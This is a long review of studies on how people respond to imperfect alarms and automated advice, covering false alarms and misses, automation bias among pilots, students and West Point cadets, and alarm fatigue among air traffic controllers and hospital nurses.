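Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The main task was to hold a drifting target in place with a joystick. The students also watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read and pressed a key when it left its permitted range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while a fourth group's gave no false alarms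 but missed 32 of the failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

Students in the third group apparently looked at the gauge even while their alarm was silent, though they had no reason to, because the alarm never missed a failure. Before any alarm or failure occurred, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 131 or less in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. In trials with no failure and no alarm, the gap between them and the perfect-alarm group was about 1.9 standard deviations. That is a very large effect, though the estimate is rough because each group had only eight students.

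Frequent false alarms also reduced the students' compliance. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. Students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds, so for response time, an alarm with frequent false alarms was worse than no alarm. The students with frequent false alarms also wrongly agreed with about a third of them, an error that other experiments have studied directly. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, so misses did no visible harm to compliance.

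Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might damage trust in the whole system because they are easy to notice, while a miss can go unnoticed. Wiczorek and colleagues made both errors equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. They saw a red or green cue before each image and got feedback after each answer. One comparison involved two groups whose green cues were right 90% of the time, but whose red cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Students relied more on green cues when red cues were more accurate, and this difference in accuracy explained about 26% of the variation in reliance. The 75% group showed no measurable reliance on green cues. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with red ones.

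Another explanation is that people fear misses and stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they have any doubts about the system. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer gave 72 students a similar task in which they could give up two points for a second look. Half of the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the rest believed they were sorting two types of tissue. With a system prone to false alarms, the cancer group often took a second look after both kinds of cue, and the tissue group did so far less often. The combined effect of the story and the type of system explained about 9% of the variation in second looks. However, the story did not significantly change how false alarms affected trust in "no target" cues, so the support for this explanation is modest.

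Some evidence suggests, however, that people can perform better when a system makes more false alarms and fewer misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while a display warned them of possible collisions. Twelve pilots used a system that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 cases, and another twelve used one with a lower alert threshold, which made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group tracked slightly better and was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. Their responses were slower only under some conditions, such as when the tracking was easy.

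Between the two alerting systems, predictive value fell only from 78% to 72%, while misses fell by more than half. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the alarm with many false alarms had a predictive value of 56%. This difference may explain part of the disagreement but not all of it, since the students in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues had already stopped relying on green cues when 75% of red ones were true.

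Manzey and colleagues also found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, every student whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time relied on them, even when as few as 10% of red lights were right. But this was a weak test because the experimenters changed only the base rate, so the groups with the least reliable red lights had the most reliable green ones, which could have hidden any loss of reliance.

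The effects of false alarms and misses therefore do not seem fully independent. None of these experiments shows misses reducing compliance, but two show fairly clearly that false alarms can reduce reliance. Designers often accept more false alarms to reduce misses, and a less obvious drawback may be that operators spend time monitoring things that the system already monitors well. This extra monitoring was wasted effort for students whose alarm never missed, but it could be useful with a real system, where an operator who keeps looking at the raw data may notice a threat that the system has missed.

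### False alarms that people can explain

The experiments above treat all false alarms alike, but a driver who sees what set off a warning may react differently from one who hears it for no apparent reason. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) separated the two cases in a driving simulator. Each of the 64 drivers drove for about 27 minutes and met 17 traffic events. Five required the driver to brake or steer to avoid a crash, and the other 12 were harmless, such as a parked car straightening its position at the kerb.

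One group of 16 drivers had no warning system, and another had one that sounded only for the five dangerous events. A third group also heard a warning at each harmless event. Lees and Lee call these warnings unnecessary, because the driver does not need them but can see what caused them. A fourth group heard the same number of extra warnings, but 100 metres before or after each harmless event, so they seemed random. The last two systems each had a predictive value of 29%.

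Drivers braked for 82% of the understandable false alarms and 35% of the unexplained ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because drivers with no warning also braked at many of the harmless events. The later, dangerous events are a fairer test, since every driver with a warning system received the same true warning. Drivers who had heard understandable false alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had heard unexplained ones braked less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system.

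Drivers' average trust, on a scale of one to five, was 3.8 for the system with understandable false alarms, 3.3 for the perfectly accurate system, and 2.5 for the system with unexplained false alarms. The type of system accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust and 35% of the variation in how much drivers slowed down for dangerous events. At the end of the drive, a parked car suddenly pulled out in front of every driver, and the type of system made no detectable difference to how they reacted.

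How people respond to an alarm therefore depends on what they can see as well as on the alarm's predictive value. When a Patriot system mistakes a descending jet for a missile, the error has an understandable cause, but a crew that sees only a missile symbol cannot know it. A display that showed why the computer had classified the jet as a missile might preserve the crew's trust in the system after the false alarm.

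More trust is not always good. Understandable false alarms made drivers more ready to brake at the next warning, and braking for nothing usually does little harm. The same readiness in a missile crew could lead them to fire at a friendly aircraft. Lees and Lee also caution that unnecessary warnings might annoy drivers over a longer period.

### Rare targets that people miss

Operators who check alerts or watch for missed threats also make detection errors. People miss a larger share of targets, and give fewer false alarms, when targets are rare than when they are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

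*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of the images were cancerous but received no feedback after the practice rounds. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, they missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones. When 10% of the images were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

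Some of this shift is reasonable, because the best threshold is higher when targets are rare. The shift becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in screening for cancer or watching for incoming missiles.

Adding more people does not necessarily help. Epping and colleagues took the majority vote of seven students for each image, and in most conditions this reduced both kinds of error. At 10% prevalence it made the miss rate worse, and the miss rate rose with the size of the group. If p is each person's chance of being right, and they judge independently, the chance that at least two out of three are right is:

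p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority of three is less likely to be right than one person whenever p, the chance that one person is right, is below one half. With p at 48.9%, the average for these students, the majority would be right about 48.4% of the time. The loss is small here, but it grows as more people vote or as each of them becomes less accurate. Three operators who expect nothing to happen can therefore outvote the one who has spotted the threat.

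Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. The app mixed these with images whose answers were already known, which it used to give users feedback and score them. Cancerous images made up 20% of the feedback images for some users and 50% for others. Half of the users answered yes or no, and the rest gave a probability.

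Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms on the images that needed labels, even though the share of cancerous cells among those images had not changed. With 20% feedback, individual users missed about 35 to 40% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of healthy ones. With balanced feedback, the two error rates were much closer together. Seeing targets often had apparently led people to require less evidence, so an operator's threshold may depend on the mix of cases in training as well as at work.

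Asking for probabilities also helped because the answers could be corrected. With 20% feedback, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of cancerous cells. People who gave probabilities tended to put them too low, and Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct for this. Correcting each person separately raised the individual miss rate to about 58%. A further correction to the group's averages lowered the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. This second correction moved many cancerous cells above the 50% line, where they counted as detected. Like the recalibration of risk scores that Pollanen studied, it did not improve the ranking of the images.

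### Students, small stakes and frequent threats

Threats were far more common in all these experiments than in air defence. The lowest base rate Manzey and colleagues used was 5% faulty containers, more than 200 times the rate of about 0.02% in the Iraq war example. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, half the trials included a failure.

False alarms were also more frequent. Drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment heard 12 in roughly 16 miles, whereas a real collision warning system in a road test with 66 drivers gave about one every 220 miles. Frequent false alarms let researchers collect enough responses to analyse, but people may respond very differently to one every minute or two than to one every few weeks.

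The stakes were small, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could earn a bonus of at most eight euros, and answering an alarm took a couple of mouse clicks. People who feared a real explosion would probably ignore fewer alarms, but people who had to shut down a plant each time they answered one might ignore more. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the ease of responding inflated compliance with the more reliable alarms and that equal penalties may have encouraged students to ignore the less reliable ones.

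Most participants were also students with an hour or two of practice, working without colleagues, commanders or standing orders. Trained operators may know from experience which alarms to expect at certain times or in certain weather, but the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments saw true and false alarms in random order and had no other information unless they could check. Field studies have not always found the same cry-wolf effect. The direction of some results, such as the drop in checking under a heavier workload, may well hold outside the laboratory. Exact figures, such as the predictive value at which people begin to respond slowly, are less likely to hold. None of these experiments tested people who had gone months or years without a true alert, as nuclear warning crews do.

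## Experiments on accepting wrong machine advice

In the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm often sounded for nothing agreed with about a third of its false alarms. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied this error directly by giving people wrong advice from a machine and counting how often they take it. The first experiments took place in simulated cockpits, and more recent ones ask people to tell friends from enemies.

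### A false engine fire

The American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began research on automation bias with NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the crew-alerting system displayed an engine-fire message. No other instrument supported it, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

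Some pilots also justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators that had confirmed the fire, though none had. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. This is a problem for any procedure that requires confirming an alert before acting, because operators may sincerely report confirmation they never had.

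The trial does not show how many pilots would have shut down the engine without an automated prompt. Aviation Today mentions a study by other researchers that did make this kind of comparison. Among crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In a later study, from 2007, pilots who saw contradictory readings took longer and checked more information. Under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. This is worrying because a missile crew may have a minute or less to notice contradictory evidence.

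### Students with a fallible monitor

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a study of 80 students, published in 1999, that compared people with and without an automated aid. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a computer screen. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the monitor could make mistakes but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

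Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

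The monitor still helped on average. At the other 88 events, students who had it responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for those without it. Over all 100 events, the scores were 89% and 84%. But a student who always followed the monitor would have scored 88%, so the students' own judgement added only about one percentage point, even though they had a perfectly reliable source on the same screen.

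The students underestimated the monitor's accuracy, putting it at 82% on average when its instructions were right 94% of the time, so overestimating it does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it made more mistakes followed fewer. But the students answered these questions after the task, and someone who never checked the monitor would have noticed few of its mistakes.

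In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. A third of them worked alone and the rest in pairs, in which a co-pilot helped watch the display while doing multiplication problems. Having a partner made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Only teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

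The co-pilots' failure to help resembles the problem of two detectors that share a cause of error. Both students saw the same message, and each could assume the other was checking it.

These experiments are more than 25 years old, and their automated monitors followed simple scripts. The exact error rates are specific to those tasks. The comparison with unaided students is still valuable because it shows that people using the machine missed events they would almost certainly have noticed without it.

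### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile.

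Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their answers in the laboratory and 67.3% online. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were correct, but accuracy fell to 53.8% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot disagreed only half the time, so the drop in accuracy over the whole task was about half as large.

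The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the online experiment, participants changed 65.1% of their answers when a plain machine displayed a different answer as text, compared with 67.9% when a talking humanoid gave one. A radar console would therefore not need a face or a voice to have this effect.

The participants were not clearly wrong to give way. They could not look at the image again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. In the laboratory, initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 among those who reversed an answer and 66 among those who kept it, so people mostly gave way when they were unsure. They were also more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and that belief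 gave them good reason to follow it.

The robot's frequent disagreement gave participants only weak grounds for suspicion, although it might have made a very attentive one suspicious. Two observers who were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only about eight targets in 12, so six agreements would not look very strange. The clearer mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. It had described itself as fallible, and participants had seen no evidence that it was any good.

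Participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "ally" than an answer of "enemy", which is encouraging for preventing friendly fire. It is uncertain whether soldiers would show the same reluctance. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military target identification and recommend tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

### A little knowledge of AI

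*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer.

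The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing that testing and training. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected the response to AI advice to follow the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They gave each participant a score based on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed 20% of their answers after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, those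 who know a little tend to trust it too much, and those who know most are more balanced.

These percentages count every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. They show that people with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it more, but not whether they deferred too much. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, so it would make sense for them to follow any competent adviser.

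The appendix contains better evidence on this point, comparing how often people corrected a wrong answer on good advice with how often they abandoned a right answer on bad advice. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of corrections rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that participants with more background were better at telling good advice from bad, though the result applies to only some of the participants.

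The top of the curve is also based on data from few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that went up to about 0.9, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

### West Point cadets and the public

Civilians may respond to advice differently from people with military training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the aircraft experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 took part for a small bonus in a course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

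The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. It treats each aircraft as a separate trial and sorts the trials into four outcomes.

| | Participant switched to match the advice | Participant did not switch |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice was wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| AI advice was right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

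By this coding, the public followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups.

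The figures of 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often wrong advice changed people's answers, because the totals behind them include rounds in which the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which would give about 1,580 trials. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519. Both estimates are so close to the published totals that the analysis must include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

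A second analysis in the paper uses only the trials with wrong advice, so it gives a better idea of the risk. The public followed this advice an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, which is still less than half as often.

The figure for rejecting correct advice has a more serious problem. If the advice was right in half of the public's trials, there were about 796 such trials, and 718 of them were coded as algorithm aversion. People are unlikely to have distrusted nine out of ten pieces of good advice. The 718 probably include everyone who kept their answer, even those who had already identified the aircraft correctly and so agreed with the AI. If so, the 45% does not measure algorithm aversion and cannot show that aversion was more common than automation bias.

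By the same estimate, the public switched to a correct answer on the AI's advice in about 80 trials and to a wrong one in 143. For the cadets, the numbers are about 30 and 20. The cadets may have been better at judging when to change their minds, although they probably had more correct first answers to lose. But the numbers are small, and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice could remove the cadets' apparent advantage.

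The paper also gives two different sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice. The tables give 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, while the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. The cadets' rate is about 60% of the public's in both sets, so the cadets clearly changed their answers less often, but the size of the difference in percentage points is uncertain.

According to the figures in the text, the cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public made almost no distinction between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that the cadets adjusted their trust to the adviser's quality. This was a sensible response to the descriptions, but it could not have made the cadets more accurate, because both advisers were equally likely to be wrong.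 The experiment did not test the effect of telling soldiers how reliable an identification aid really is.

### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and receive some training in working with AI. Their average score for background in AI was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public.

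The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were mostly men at one American institution, while the public sample was mostly women and came from nine countries. The cadets took the survey three years later, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had become familiar. They also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public.

The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. None of these factors had a detectable effect of its own. This weakens the argument that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, and does not reproduce the pattern Horowitz and Kahn found. But the new analysis looked only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall. Scores on five practice aircraft are also a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may not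 have removed the cadets' advantage.

Another possible explanation is that the cadets, who expect to command soldiers, paid more attention than the public. The practice rounds had no time limit, and participants had a guide to the features they needed to look for, so a score of 52% suggests that some of the public were barely trying. Someone who clicked at random would start with the right answer half the time and change it half the time, so a quarter of their trials with wrong advice would count as automation bias even if they had not read the advice.

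Surveys of what military personnel think about AI are inconclusive. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the public. Kahn and colleagues also cite studies by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment on trust in AI within the US military. They report that participants trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how the military should use and oversee it.

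*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those who had the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. But such statements are a poor guide to how people act on machine advice, since the pilots in the engine-fire trial also described a careful policy that they had just failed to follow.

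### When following advice makes sense

Whether someone should accept advice depends on how accurate they and the adviser are. Suppose that an adviser is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the participant. If the adviser disagrees with someone who is right 52% of the time, like the average member of the public in the practice rounds, the chance that the person's first answer was correct is:

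(0.52 × 0.2) ÷ (0.52 × 0.2 + 0.48 × 0.8) = 21%

That person should clearly switch. For someone who is right 77% of the time, like the average cadet, the chance is 46%, so switching makes little difference. Two groups could therefore change their answers at very different rates without either being biased.

In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, so anyone with some skill would have done best to ignore it. The participants could not know this because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. Those who followed wrong advice may have reasonably trusted an adviser with "extensive testing and training", and those who rejected correct advice may have had good reason to be sure of their own answers. Kahn and colleagues note that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The older experiments with students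 provide stronger evidence of bias because the students knew that the gauges were always right.

Real warning systems also make mistakes much less often than the systems in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system label thousands of tracks correctly may be more likely to accept one wrong label than a student who has seen several mistakes in an hour. Frequent false alarms can instead make operators distrust warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

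None of the identification experiments used a realistic mix of friends and enemies. In the Iraq example, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a crew that rejected every missile alert would usually be right but would let all nine missiles through. The West Point results combine friends mistaken for enemies with enemies mistaken for friends, so they do not show how often wrong advice led people to mistake a friend for an enemy, the error that leads to friendly fire.

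Participants also lost nothing by being wrong. The cadets earned their bonus for completing the survey, whatever their score. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could mean the deaths of children, and the participants reported taking the task seriously, but they knew it was a simulation. A real crew might be more willing to accept a hostile label because they feared a missile, or less willing because they feared killing a friendly pilot. Rejecting correct information can be just as deadly, as when the crew of the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655.

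The advice in the identification experiments was only a verdict of friend or enemy. A language model could also provide an explanation, which might make a wrong answer more convincing or help the operator spot the mistake. These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

The identification experiments also required people to give their own answer before they saw the advice. They therefore always looked at the target first, so the experiments could not measure errors of omission. Skitka's students had no such requirement, and they missed 41% of the events that their monitor failed to announce. A Patriot crew works under similar conditions, because the computer has usually classified a track before anyone looks at it.

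## Observation of working alarm systems

In the laboratory, the people who slowed down or stopped answering after false alarms were mostly students. Researchers can use recordings of air traffic controllers, nurses and security guards at work to see whether people who answer alerts for a living do the same. The largest difference so far is between controllers, who seem to cope well with false alarms, and nurses, who answer more slowly when there are more alarms.

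### Controllers who act before the alert

En route controllers direct aircraft between airports. Their computers project each aircraft's path and give a conflict alert when the projected paths bring two aircraft closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied 495 of these alerts from US control centres. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper by the same team on nearly the same number of alerts, describes the method. The team used recorded radar tracks from five centres to determine whether each alert was true, whether either aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took, and whether the aircraft came too close. They counted a change of path as a response by the controller.

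Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. Controllers at those centres did not respond later either. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, because they had seen the conflict on their screens.

This result conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it seems to. Even where 58% of alerts were false, 42% were true, just above the 39% at which most people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still responded quickly. The controllers' alerts may have been true often enough for them to keep responding.

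*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined what controllers said on the radio before and after alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, asked for the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The team matched 607 conflict alerts to voice recordings and transcribed everything said to or about the aircraft from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it.

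Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en route alerts and 44% of those nearer airports. None of these cases led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. Many alerts needed no response. About half the aircraft in the en route alerts had a special status, such as military aircraft training in reserved airspace, and 31% of en route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any instruction to have taken effect. When controllers did respond, they acted before the alert for 67% of the aircraft.

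The voice recordings also show why radar tracks alone may miss some controller responses. More than 90% of the aircraft that received a response got a spoken advisory about nearby traffic, while only about a third got an instruction to change course, height or speed. An advisory may leave no trace on radar, so some of the "non-responses" that Wickens and colleagues counted could have been spoken advisories.

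Slow responses are just as hard to interpret. When a controller's first action was an advisory given after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues suspect that controllers had looked at the two aircraft, seen no immediate danger and waited to see how the situation developed, although in a laboratory the delay would look like a strong cry-wolf effect. In three cases the first action was an instruction plainly aimed at the conflict, and the median delay was about four seconds. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that controllers could act quickly when they thought they had to.

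Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, or alerts that followed their rules correctly but gave the controller no useful information. The estimate probably combines alerts that got no response with alerts where the controller had already acted, since together they give almost exactly this range. If so, an alert that a controller wrongly ignored would also count as a nuisance, as long as the aircraft happened to stay far enough apart.

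Allendoerfer and colleagues urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because frequent interruptions add work and may desensitise controllers. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert software. They have the better evidence on desensitisation, since they looked for its effects directly and did not find them. But they compared only five centres, and neither study measured how much attention the useless alerts took from other work.

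*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a conflict alert system in West African upper airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. The controllers also had other, accurate tools for spotting conflicts early. Two true alerts are too few to tell whether the false ones made controllers slower to respond to a true one.

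### Nurses who answer late

Hospital monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves its set limits. *Variations in Alarm Burden, Source, and Cause Across Inpatient Units* (2024) counted 7.9 million alarms at one children's hospital in 2019, or 94 per patient per day. Researchers usually count "nonactionable" alarms, which require no response from staff. These include both false alarms and correct readings that turn out to be harmless.

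Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each room. Research assistants and doctors judged from the video whether each alarm had required action. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% required action in intensive care and only 1.0% on a general ward. When an alarm sounded with no clinician present, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

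| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 or more alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slow responses became much slower. In a statistical model that smoothed the data, response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. In both places, the difference between the middle and top alarm-count groups could be due to chance.

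The pattern fits a cry-wolf effect, but it has other possible causes. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were, and a nurse busy with one patient will be late to another regardless of earlier alarms. The top group was also small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. Each alarm during an absence counted separately, so a few long absences from patients with frequent alarms could have produced many of the slowest times. The researchers called the work exploratory and mentioned one earlier study with a similar result, in which nurses responded more slowly to low-oxygen alarms from the adult orthopaedic patients who had the most alarms.

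In a larger study published in 2017, researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours, according to the hospital's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* Of 11,745 alarms, the researchers judged 50 too important to miss. Half of all alarms took 10.4 minutes or more to answer, HealthDay reports, but nurses answered the important ones in about a minute. The hospital concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

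Much of what looks like alarm fatigue may be sensible sorting. Nurses responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and to alarms from patients whose earlier alarms they had answered. They responded more slowly when family members were at the bedside, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) also lists mental and physical fatigue among the influences, and the hospital found that responses slowed slightly with each hour of a shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than other nurses. They may not yet have learned which alarms they could safely leave, or may not yet have become used to ignoring alarms. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and response times alone can't show which is right.

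There are also reasons to be cautious about the one-minute figure. In the earlier study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. If the later study used the same definition, a nurse's quick arrival could make an alarm more likely to be classed as important, while a dangerous spell that passed before anyone came might look harmless on video. Fifty alarms are also too few to show how often a nurse would misjudge one.

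The newest large study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the high-severity time, while only about five extra alarms an hour added one second to the low-severity time. The quietest department had an alarm every two minutes and the busier ones had one every 30 seconds. By these estimates, an increase from the lower rate to the higher one would slow responses to high-severity alarms by less than a second and to low-severity alarms by about 19 seconds.

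So the slowing appears again, but mostly where it does the least harm. However, the Swedish team measured when somebody confirmed the alarm. Confirming an alarm may take less effort than walking to a room, and a person can do it without thinking much about the patient.

### The break-in at Y-12

In July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant with hundreds of false alarms a month, and reached the uranium store. They sang and chanted there until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by the watchdog group POGO.

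The fullest account is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the US Department of Energy's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. Security staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but they did not send anyone promptly. One officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the nearby gun port or window. Another searched the area with a movable camera but did not notice the intruders in the picture. Officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

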